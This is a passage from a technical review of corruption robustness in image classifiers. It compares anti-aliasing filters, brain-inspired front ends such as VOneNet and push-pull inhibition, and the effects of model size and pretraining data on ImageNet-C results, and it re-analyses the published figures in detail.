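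Accuracy depended heavily on where the module was placed. Smoothing the patch embeddings lowered Swin-T's clean accuracy slightly, to 81.0%. Smoothing after the shortcut lowered it to 79.8%, and smoothing the patch merging, the step that reduces resolution between stages, lowered it to 79.5%. Qian and colleagues explain that smoothing only the attention output loses little information because the shortcut still carries the original values. Smoothing the last two stages also hurt performance, in contrast to the depth-adaptive design for convolutional networks.

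### Less aliasing or more smoothing

Besides preventing aliasing, blurring averages out noise, lets each value depend on a larger area of the image, and smooths the gradients during training. The controls by Vasconcelos and colleagues separate some of these effects. Blurring every convolution lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and using wider filters on both sides of every convolution lowered it by 15, which suggests that smoothing is not useful in itself. To test the effect of a larger area, they combined the blur with the reduction in resolution and put both before the learned filter. This gave 76.6% accuracy inside the blocks, barely better than no filter, and 74.9% at max-pooling, clearly worse.

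They also removed one sixteenth of the frequencies at a time from the test images. The network with filters did better than the ordinary one whichever band was missing, while RandAugment helped only when the lowest frequencies were missing. This is consistent with aliasing, which spreads errors over the whole spectrum.

These controls measure clean accuracy, so they provide little evidence about corruption robustness. However, *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) reports that filters at operations unrelated to subsampling make a network less robust on ImageNet-C. Zhang's results are less clear-cut. When he blurred before taking the maximum, the wrong order in theory, shift consistency on CIFAR-10 was 98.6%, almost the same as the 98.8% for the correct order, although accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

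The results on transformers fit the aliasing explanation worst. Qian and colleagues' filters hurt at both steps that reduce resolution but helped at attention, which keeps every position. General smoothing explains this better. Wang and colleagues describe other work in which smoothing feature maps flattens the loss landscape. That work explains the benefits of global average pooling in the same way. In ResNets, preventing aliasing probably explains most of the gain in clean accuracy, but there is little effective robustness for either explanation to account for.

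### ConvNeXt and pretrained networks

Zhang, Vasconcelos and Qian trained only on ImageNet, and the most modern network for which they report an mCE is Swin-T, so their scores provide no direct evidence about ConvNeXt or networks with large-scale pretraining. The closest evidence is from EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network newer than ResNet-50, whose layers that reduce resolution contain 3×3 filters and have no shortcut beside them. Vasconcelos and colleagues' filters raised its clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.98 for ResNet-50.

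ConvNeXt also lacks the weak point of ResNet-50. It reduces resolution in separate layers outside the shortcuts, and the 2×2 filters in these layers can at least learn to average the four positions they cover. The 16×16 filters in a ViT's patch layer can also learn to average, since they cover every pixel of the patch. Extra blurring therefore probably helps these networks little, though none of the studies above tested this.

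Recent work focuses on image shifts and theory. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) treats a strided convolution as a filter bank and derives two training objectives that suppress aliasing and make the layer more numerically stable. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note that ViTs are more sensitive to small shifts than ordinary convolutional networks. They combine alias-free downsampling and activations with a linear form of attention that also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Their network has competitive clean accuracy and is more robust than others of its size when an attacker chooses the shift.

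*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs a trained network several times with the patch grid in different positions, realigns the outputs and averages them. The network itself is unchanged, so the method can be used with pretrained models, but it requires one full forward pass per grid position.

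## Front ends modelled on the visual system

Anti-aliasing filters are fixed, but the convolutions around them still learn from the training images. Some neuroscientists go further and replace the whole first block of a convolutional network with a fixed model of early vision, then train the remaining layers as usual. In primates, visual signals travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1). A learned first layer can pick up any pattern that helps on clean photographs, including fine detail that noise destroys. A front end with fixed filters modelled on the brain is less able to do this.

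### VOneNet

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared 30 trained networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network predicted the neurons' responses, the better it withstood weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. They did not run this comparison for common corruptions. They then built VOneNet, whose first block imitates V1. An image passes through the ResNet-50 version in four steps:

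1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters reduces the 224×224 image to 56×56 positions. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and each one reads a single colour channel. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in V1.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which replace negative responses with zero and therefore respond only to stripes in the right position. The other half imitate complex cells, which add the squares of two filter outputs a quarter of a cycle apart. As stripes move across the image, the two outputs vary like a cosine and a sine, whose squares always add up to one. A complex cell therefore responds equally to the stripes wherever they lie.
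3. The block rescales the responses to match V1 neurons, which fire 0.324 spikes on average in 25 milliseconds, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the response. At a response of 0.324 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The noise stays on during testing.
4. A 1×1 convolution with learned weights compresses the 512 channels to the number the next layer expects, and the ordinary ResNet-50 takes over.

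Written out, the filter in the first step is

$$G(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates after rotation to the filter's orientation, $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, $\varphi$ shifts them, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch.

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with two ResNet-50s that other researchers had made robust through training.

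| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Trained on adversarial attacks | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Trained on learned noise and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

VOneNet is 35 points more accurate than the ordinary network under adversarial attack but only 1.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-C, and it is 3.9 points less accurate on clean images. The ordinary network's corruption accuracy is about five points below Taori and colleagues' trend line, and VOneNet's is about three points above it. Effective robustness therefore rises by about eight points, but nearly seven of those come from the drop in clean accuracy, which lowers the expected corruption accuracy. Dapello and colleagues report moderate gains on noise, blur and digital corruptions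 and none on weather.

Their ablations show which parts of the block help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after they removed or altered one part and retrained the network.

| Change to VOneNet | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform instead of measured filter settings | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No high-frequency filters | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No low-frequency filters | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
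| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No added noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

Dapello and colleagues' conclusion that all the parts work together to improve robustness holds only for the combined score, which depends mostly on the attacks. The network did better on common corruptions without the noise, the complex cells or the high-frequency filters.

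Without the noise, VOneNet has 74.3% clean accuracy and 41.5% corruption accuracy. Its corruption accuracy is 2.7 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, and its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Yang and colleagues' frozen first layer, which is not modelled on the brain, gave a ResNet-50 a similar trade-off.

Researchers still disagree about how closely the filters must match V1. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) argue from tests on small images that the match is essential. In the ablation above, however, uniformly sampled settings reduced performance on corruptions by only about one point, though these settings were still within the biological range.

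### Ensembles of V1 variants

Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, adapted VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with eight versions of the V1 block, which differ in their filter frequencies, cell types and noise. They also averaged the outputs of all eight versions. The table shows the average accuracy over each group of corruptions in Tiny ImageNet-C, with brightness counted as weather.

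| Network | Clean (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Standard VOneNet | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| VOneNet without noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| VOneNet, medium frequencies only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| VOneNet, low frequencies only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
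| Eight ResNet-18s | 62.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| Eight standard VOneNets | 56.8 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Eight different VOneNets | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 |

The standard VOneNet is less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 on weather and digital corruptions. It scores 17.7% on fog, compared with 22.8% for the ResNet-18, and 6.2% on contrast, compared with 10.5%. The added noise is probably the reason. If fog cuts a response to a quarter, the noise variance also falls to a quarter, but its standard deviation falls only to a half, so the signal becomes half as strong relative to the noise. The version without noise scores 22.4% on fog and 9.2% on contrast, which fits this explanation.

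An ensemble of eight different VOneNets has about the same clean accuracy as one ResNet-18 and classifies 7.8 percentage points more corrupted images correctly. Baidya and colleagues report this as a 38% improvement, a relative figure that looks large because the ResNet-18 gets only 23% of corrupted images right. An ensemble of eight ResNet-18s is a fairer comparison because it needs a similar amount of computation. The VOneNet ensemble is 5.7 points more accurate than that ensemble on corrupted images and 3.6 points less accurate on clean ones. The variety among the VOneNets also matters, because eight copies of the standard version score 3.1 points lower on corrupted images than eight different ones.

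Baidya and colleagues then tried to compress the ensemble into one network through distillation. A distilled VOneNet without noise reached 57.8% clean accuracy, with a relative gain of 13% over ResNet-18 on corrupted images. Distillation barely improved an ordinary ResNet-18 or a VOneNet with noise.

### A retina and thalamus stage

In biological vision, the retina and thalamus process an image before it reaches V1, but VOneNet feeds raw pixel values to its V1 filters. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a fixed block that models these earlier stages, either alone or in front of the V1 block.

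The new block starts with light adaptation. It subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel and divides by the same average:

$$x_{\mathrm{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

A pixel of 120 in an area with an average of 100 becomes (120 − 100) / 100 = 0.2. If the light doubles, the values are 240 and 200, and the result is still 0.2. If haze instead adds 100 to every pixel, the values are 220 and 200, and the result drops to 0.1.

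The block then applies difference-of-Gaussians filters, which subtract a wide blur from a narrow one and so respond most to spots of a certain size. Three channels compare colours, such as red against green, and imitate the midget cells of the retina. The fourth ignores colour and imitates parasol cells. Only this fourth channel also goes through contrast normalization:

$$x_{\mathrm{CN}}=\frac{x_{\mathrm{DoG}}}{0.3+\sqrt{x_{\mathrm{DoG}}^2*w}}$$

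The square root measures the typical strength of nearby responses, weighted by a Gaussian $w$. If a response and its surroundings both have strength 0.9, the output is 0.75. At a third of the contrast, both have strength 0.3 and the output is 0.5, so a threefold change in the input becomes a 1.5-fold change in the output. For faint signals, the constant 0.3 dominates the denominator and the normalization has little effect.

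Piper and colleagues trained each network four times on Tiny ImageNet, with the V1 noise switched off. The corruption accuracies below are averages over the 15 types.

| Front end | ResNet-18 clean (%) | ResNet-18 corrupted (%) | VGG16 clean (%) | VGG16 corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 | 45.1 | 16.8 |
| V1 | 57.4 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 17.3 |
| Retina and thalamus | 57.6 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 19.1 |
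| Both | 55.7 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 20.4 |

The retina and thalamus block alone improves ResNet-18 by 2.7 points, slightly more than the V1 block does, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Both blocks together improve it by 3.9 points, less than the sum of the separate gains. Piper and colleagues suggest that the retina block makes the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast, while the V1 block makes it less sensitive to position and to whether a pattern is light or dark.

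The results on low contrast only weakly support this. Accuracy on the contrast corruption rises from 9.3% to 11.5% with the retina block, which is still very low. (The published table lists these numbers under brightness, but the two columns seem to be swapped, since Baidya's ResNet-18 also does far worse on contrast than on brightness.) Gains also depend on the network behind the front end. With both blocks, ResNet-18 improves least on blur in relative terms, while VGG16 improves most on blur.

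### Divisive normalization

Contrast normalization is one form of divisive normalization, in which a cell's response is divided by the pooled activity of other cells. Cirincione et al. (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added such a layer to the V1 stage of a VOneNet. Their network kept 99% of the ordinary network's clean accuracy and had a relative gain of 18% on corrupted images. Piper and colleagues got about the same relative gain from their two blocks together, but lost more clean accuracy. The new layer matched V1 better on some response properties, such as how neurons react to contrast, but not on all.

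*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) reports a much smaller gain. The experiment built several V1 mechanisms into a network, froze the layers that matched the brain data, and trained only the final classifier on Tiny ImageNet. Tuned normalization, which weights the neighbouring cells in the pool, was the only mechanism that raised overall accuracy on corrupted images, from 27.8% to 28.3%. The largest gain, on pixelation, was 1.3 points. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the 18% depends on more than normalization.

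### Push-pull inhibition

Some V1 cells receive excitation from a preferred pattern and inhibition from the same pattern with light and dark reversed. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, built this into the first convolution of a ResNet. The "push" filter $w$ learns as usual, and the "pull" filter is its mirror image in contrast:

$$w_{\mathrm{pull}}=-w+w_{\max}+w_{\min}$$

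$$y=r(x*w)-\alpha\,r(x*w_{\mathrm{pull}}*\mathbf{1})+b$$

Here $r$ is ReLU, $\mathbf{1}$ is a small averaging filter, $b$ is a bias, and $\alpha$ sets the inhibition strength. If the push filter is (−1, 1), the pull filter is (1, −1). A step from dark to light gives a push response of 1 and no pull response. Random noise triggers push at some positions and pull at others, so the two cancel on average, whereas a ReLU alone would turn it into a positive signal. These filters are constrained but still learned, whereas VOneNet's are fixed.

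Bennabhaktula and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks for only 20 epochs, to make experiments faster.

| Network | Error without push-pull (%) | Error with push-pull (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50 with anti-aliasing filters | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AutoAugment | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 52.2 | 50.0 |
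| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.2 | 66.6 |

These are errors on ImageNet-C, which the team calls mCE without dividing them by AlexNet's errors. Their best network, ResNet-50 with PRIME and push-pull, has an error of 49.95%, or a standard mCE of about 63. One leaderboard lists it at 69.4, which doesn't match. The claim that 49.95% is the best result ever for a ResNet-50 is wrong if the figures in Wang and colleagues' survey are right, since PRIME alone has an error of about 45% there. PRIME probably does worse in the team's experiments because of the short training.

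The gain of about two points is consistent across augmentations, but the corruptions that improve most are not the ones the theory predicts. Bennabhaktula and colleagues argue that push-pull suppresses high-frequency corruptions, and on CIFAR-10-C it cut a ResNet-50's errors on Gaussian and shot noise by 12% to 14%. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50's errors fell by only 1% to 2% on the three kinds of noise but by 19% on pixelation, which accounts for almost 40% of the total relative gain. Most of the inhibition strengths that the networks learned were close to zero, so they made little use of the pull filter.

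A fixed, stronger inhibition improved robustness further but lowered clean accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18's errors on corrupted images fell by about 7% relative to the ordinary network, while its clean error rose from 20.7% to about 25%.

### Clean accuracy, augmentation and network size

The loss of clean accuracy is the easiest objection to answer, because it comes largely from the noise in the V1 block. That noise helps against adversarial attacks but not against common corruptions on ImageNet, so a network meant to handle fog and blur can leave it out. Piper's retina block lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with ResNet-18 and 1.4 points with VGG16, and Cirincione's normalization lowered it by about 1% in relative terms.

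These front ends compare less well with data augmentation. In Dapello and colleagues' comparison, training on learned noise and stylized images raised accuracy on corrupted images 12.6 points above VOneNet's, and clean accuracy was also higher. Baidya and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the training images of an ordinary ResNet-18, which raised accuracy on corrupted images by 11% and lowered clean accuracy by 6%, both in relative terms. Their standard VOneNet gained 6% to 9% on corrupted images, depending on the averaging method, and lost 11% on clean images. The second comparison somewhat favours augmentation because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, whereas the stylization used in the first is not.

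Dapello and colleagues reply that a front end requires no extra training and can be combined with augmentation. The push-pull results support the second claim, since the gain of about two points remained after every augmentation in the table. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) redesigned the retina and thalamus block to match more recordings from the brain and again put it in front of the V1 block. Their networks beat ordinary ones by 8.5% on a combined benchmark, and adding the front end to strong augmentation gave 7.3% more than augmentation alone. But the benchmark mixes common corruptions with adversarial attacks and changes in image style. VOneNet's gain on attacks was almost 30 times its gain on corruptions, so the new front end's improvement on corruptions alone may be small.

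A front end may also help less in larger networks, but the experiments on Tiny ImageNet cannot show whether it does. The largest network in the 2020 to 2024 experiments reported above is a ResNet-50. These teams trained their networks on ImageNet or smaller datasets, so they did not test a front end on a network with large-scale pretraining. Such a test would take a lot of compute, because the later layers of a pretrained network are trained on the output of its own first layer and would need at least some retraining. Marques told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that his group chose to build on neuroscience instead of training ever larger models on massive datasets.

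*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a fixed filter that is placed in front of a standard network and modelled on the electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. The paper reports gains against adversarial attacks, but these do not show whether the filter helps with noise, blur or fog.

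## Model size

A larger network usually has better clean accuracy, so it usually makes fewer errors on corrupted images too. A fair test of the effect of size would keep the architecture family, training recipe and pretraining data the same. Few published comparisons keep all three the same. The benefit of size also depends heavily on the number of training images.

### Networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone

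The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes several model families in several sizes, all trained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet. MaxViT, which is new in this table, combines convolutions with attention inside small windows and attention across a coarse grid. The last column again uses Taori and colleagues' trend line.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (points) |
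|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 80.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | −6 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 81.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 | −2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 82.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | −3 |
| MaxViT-S | 69 | 84.4 | 61.4 | 49.1 | −2 |
| MaxViT-B | 119 | 84.9 | 63.5 | 46.5 | −1 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 | 84.9 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 0 |
| VOLO-D3 | 86 | 85.2 | 62.7 | 46.9 | −2 |
| VOLO-D4 | 193 | 85.9 | 64.7 | 44.8 | −2 |
| VOLO-D5 | 295 | 86.1 | 66.1 | 42.9 | −1 |
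| MViTv2-B | 51 | 84.2 | 65.3 | 44.5 | +3 |
| MViTv2-L | 218 | 85.1 | 67.2 | 41.9 | +3 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests of existing checkpoints, corruption accuracy rises by nine points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, while the gain in clean accuracy predicts a rise of only four. This may overstate the effect of size, because the two networks may have had different training recipes. When Bai and colleagues trained both with the full DeiT recipe, the difference in corruption accuracy was 4.5 points. Their ResNets with 50, 101 and 200 layers lie one to two points above the trend line relating corruption accuracy to clean accuracy, and DeiT-S and DeiT-B both lie about five points above it. With the recipe fixed, increasing a network's size raised its corruption accuracy by about as much as the gain in clean accuracy predicted.

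The transformers in the table behave similarly. VOLO-D5 has 209 million more parameters than VOLO-D3, and its corruption accuracy is 3.4 points higher. Its clean accuracy predicts a gain of about two points. MViTv2-L's corruption accuracy is two points higher than MViTv2-B's, as its clean accuracy predicts.

Parameter count is also a poor predictor of corruption robustness across architecture families. EdgeNeXt-B, a hybrid of convolution and attention with 19 million parameters, has an mCE of 53.2, while ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network with 127 million, has an mCE of 52.9.

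### The ceiling near 100 million parameters

Wang and colleagues plotted mCE against parameter count for 35 networks. They report that mCE improved roughly linearly up to about 100 million parameters and very little beyond that, and conclude that increasing model size is an inefficient way to improve robustness.

Plotting mCE against parameter count on a linear scale can mislead, because the curve flattens even if every doubling of size lowers mCE by the same amount. The gain per doubling is a fairer measure. Among the benchmark's smaller families, each doubling lowered mCE by four to nine points in ResNet, EfficientNet, EdgeNeXt and CoAtNet, but by less than two in DenseNet. In MaxViT, VOLO and MViTv2, each doubling lowered it by one to two points, so their gains did slow. Their clean accuracy also rose by less than a point from the smallest version to the largest, which suggests that they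 had too few training images to benefit much from more parameters.

The same benchmark includes networks with extra pretraining data, and for these networks the ceiling mostly disappears. The next table compares two sizes of one model family with the same pretraining data. BEiTv2 is a ViT that first learns to predict the content of hidden image patches. WIT-400M is the set of 400 million captioned web images that OpenAI used to train its CLIP models.

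| Step | Pretraining data | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Gain in corruption accuracy (points) | Gain predicted from clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B to Swin-L | ImageNet-21k | 88 → 197 | 44.7 → 41.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| BEiTv2-B to BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
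| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 87 → 304 | 50.3 → 48.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 304 → 632 | 48.3 → 39.8 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | WIT-400M | 87 → 304 | 50.7 → 38.7 | 9.9 | 6.5 |

The ConvNeXt results fit the claim that robustness reaches a ceiling as models grow, but the BEiTv2 results contradict it. The LAION-2B networks also contradict it, because they gain little from the first increase in size and a lot from the second. These uneven gains suggest that fine-tuning details matter as well as size. For example, the benchmark's plain ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k has only 78.0% clean accuracy, so the 22-point mCE gap between it and the corresponding ViT-L/16 probably reflects a weak checkpoint more than the difference in size.

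Wang and colleagues' argument that the improvement does not justify the extra computation is better supported. VOLO gains only 3.4 percentage points of corruption accuracy from 3.4 times as many parameters.

### How pretraining data changes the value of size

Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide the best test of size and data together. They tested ViTs and BiT ResNets of different sizes, each pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, and all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The "x3" in a name such as ResNet-50x3 means that every layer is three times its normal width. The table gives corruption accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The corruption average covers 19 types, including the four extra types meant for tuning, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 15-type averages above.

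| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 46.1 (76.8) | 53.0 (80.1) | 51.3 (79.0) |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 50.2 (78.0) | 58.1 (82.4) | 59.0 (81.6) |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 51.1 (80.0) | 59.9 (84.1) | 64.2 (84.9) |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 53.4 (80.3) | 63.1 (84.5) | 69.2 (86.3) |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 54.5 (80.4) | 65.3 (84.8) | 73.4 (87.3) |
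| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 48.8 (73.4) | 62.8 (81.3) | 62.8 (80.7) |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 52.2 (77.9) | 65.8 (84.0) | 67.7 (84.1) |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 47.7 (71.2) | 65.1 (81.0) | 70.9 (84.4) |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 49.3 (76.5) | 70.0 (85.1) | 76.1 (87.1) |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | – | 71.1 (85.1) | 78.7 (88.3) |

When both models are trained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 is three points worse than ViT-B/16 on corrupted images, and it is also worse on clean ones. With JFT-300M pretraining, it is eight points better on corrupted images. Little in a ViT's design is specific to images, and 1.3 million images are apparently too few to train ViT-L/16's 307 million parameters well.

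The training recipe also matters. DeiT-B, with 86 million parameters, was clearly more robust than DeiT-S in Bai and colleagues' tests, although both were trained only on ImageNet-1k. Strong augmentation can therefore delay the point at which a larger ViT stops improving.

The table below gives the average change in error rate on corrupted images per doubling of parameters. It compares the smallest ResNet with the largest, and ViT-B/16 with the largest ViT available.

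| Pretraining data | Images (millions) | ResNets | ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 | −3% | +3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 | −5% | −6% |
| JFT-300M | 300 | −11% | −14% |

These are relative changes, so −14% means, for example, that an error of 30% falls to about 26%. In both families, doubling model size reduces error much more when the model is trained on more data.

Clean accuracy still predicts most of this gain. Corruption accuracy rises by 11.0 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14 with JFT-300M pretraining, and the trend line predicts 10.9. It rises by 22 points from the smallest ResNet to the largest, and the line predicts 20. The ImageNet-21k ViTs deviate more, gaining 5.3 points where clean accuracy predicts 2.8.

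Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs outperform ResNets only with enough pretraining images, but on ImageNet-C they do so with relatively few. Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 classifies 65.8% of corrupted images correctly, slightly more than a ResNet with eleven times as many parameters. Even with ImageNet-1k pretraining, ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50x3, although the other three ViTs do worse than the much smaller ResNet-101x1. The paper also suggests that the ViTs' lead will keep growing with model size, but this is an extrapolation from three ViT sizes.

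### Depth, width and patch size

Deepening ResNet-50 improved corruption accuracy more per added parameter than widening it, with both ImageNet-1k and JFT-300M. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so tripling the network's width multiplies its parameters by nine. With ImageNet-1k, this added 184 million parameters and raised corruption accuracy by 5.0 points, while doubling the depth added 22 million and raised it by 4.1 points. With JFT-300M, the wider network gained 12.9 points and the deeper one 7.8.

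A ViT applies nearly all its weights once to every patch, so the number of multiplications is roughly its parameter count times the number of patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues enlarged most images to 384×384 pixels, which gives 144 patches of 32×32 or 576 patches of 16×16. ViT-B/16 therefore needs about four times the computation of ViT-B/32 with almost the same number of parameters. Its corruption accuracy is three to five points higher, depending on the pretraining data. A gain of six to nine points would be expected from its higher clean accuracy, so this result agrees with the earlier finding that large patches raise effective robustness.

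ViT-L/32 and ViT-B/16 need about the same computation, since 307 million parameters × 144 patches is 44 billion and 86 million × 576 is 50 billion. When pretrained on JFT-300M, they have nearly equal clean accuracy, but the larger ViT-L/32 is 3.2 points more accurate on corrupted images. It is slightly behind with ImageNet-21k and well behind with ImageNet-1k. With enough pretraining images, more parameters and large patches therefore gave better robustness than fewer parameters and small patches, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of patch size.

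Large networks often take higher-resolution inputs, which add computation but not parameters. ViT-H/14 used a different input size from the other ViTs, so some of its lead over ViT-L/16 may come from input size rather than its 632 million parameters.

### The DINOv2 networks

DINOv2 allows a cleaner comparison of model sizes, because Oquab and colleagues pretrained all four sizes on the same 142 million images and tested them at 224 pixels with a linear probe. The corruption accuracies below are estimates. They assume the published ImageNet-C scores are mCE and multiply them by AlexNet's average error to approximate each model's error rate.

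| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Corruption accuracy (%, estimated) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 22 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 57 | +2 |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 | 84.5 | 42.7 | 66 | +3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 307 | 86.3 | 31.5 | 75 | +7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,100 | 86.5 | 28.2 | 78 | +9 |

Here, larger models gain more robustness than their clean accuracy accounts for. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L lowers mCE by 11.2 points, although ViT-L is far larger than the 100 million parameters at which gains supposedly stop. The last increase in size lowers mCE by another 3.3 points, equivalent to about 2.6 points of corruption accuracy, while clean accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. BEiTv2, which is also first trained without labels, shows a similar rise above the trend line, whereas the supervised ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M stay parallel to it.

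However, Oquab and colleagues trained only the largest of the four networks, ViT-g, from scratch, and then distilled it into the three smaller ones. For comparison, they also trained a separate ViT-L from scratch. It reached 84.5% clean accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the distilled ViT-L and 86.5% for ViT-g. On their average score for hard photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, the ViT-L trained from scratch reached 69.5, the distilled ViT-L 74.5 and ViT-g 77.0. Distillation thus closed 90% of the gap to ViT-g on clean images but only two thirds of the gap on the shifted ones.

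Small networks trained from scratch would probably do worse than the table shows, so the series probably understates the total benefit of size. But the last step, which adds robustness and almost no clean accuracy, may partly reflect distillation, which passes on clean accuracy more completely than robustness. An ImageNet-C score for the ViT-L trained from scratch would test this, but Oquab and colleagues do not report one.

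The last step is also smaller than the 4.1-point improvement in mCE that the same ViT-g showed when tested at 448 pixels instead of 224, although with a different probe.

Oquab and colleagues also compared their 142 million images with the 14 million of ImageNet-22k at several model sizes. The larger set helped more as the networks grew. ViT-g reached the same clean accuracy on ImageNet with either set, but it did better on most other tests with the larger one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different training method.

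### Scaling studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover more networks but make fewer controlled comparisons. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) examines whether a network's tolerance of shrunken images depends on its clean accuracy, parameter count or architecture. It compares 20 networks by characteristic scale, a measure chosen to allow comparison between networks with different clean accuracies. The networks have 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters, so the study does not cover models above 100 million.

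*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pictures that gradually change into another style, such as a cartoon or a painting, or fill with snow, fog or dust. It reports rCE, again with AlexNet as the reference, for five sizes of DeiT III, a ViT family with a modern training recipe. The scores from smallest to largest were 74.7, 75.8, 61.0, 57.4 and 58.2, so the largest network was no better than the second largest. Dünkel and colleagues attribute part of the overall improvement to higher clean accuracy, which is reasonable because rCE falls as clean accuracy rises even when models stay on the trend line.

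Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate size from data statistically. They tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. For each network they measured a failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that it gets wrong after a change to the image. They averaged this over six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C, random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and new backgrounds. Their fit is

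$$\text{failure rate} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

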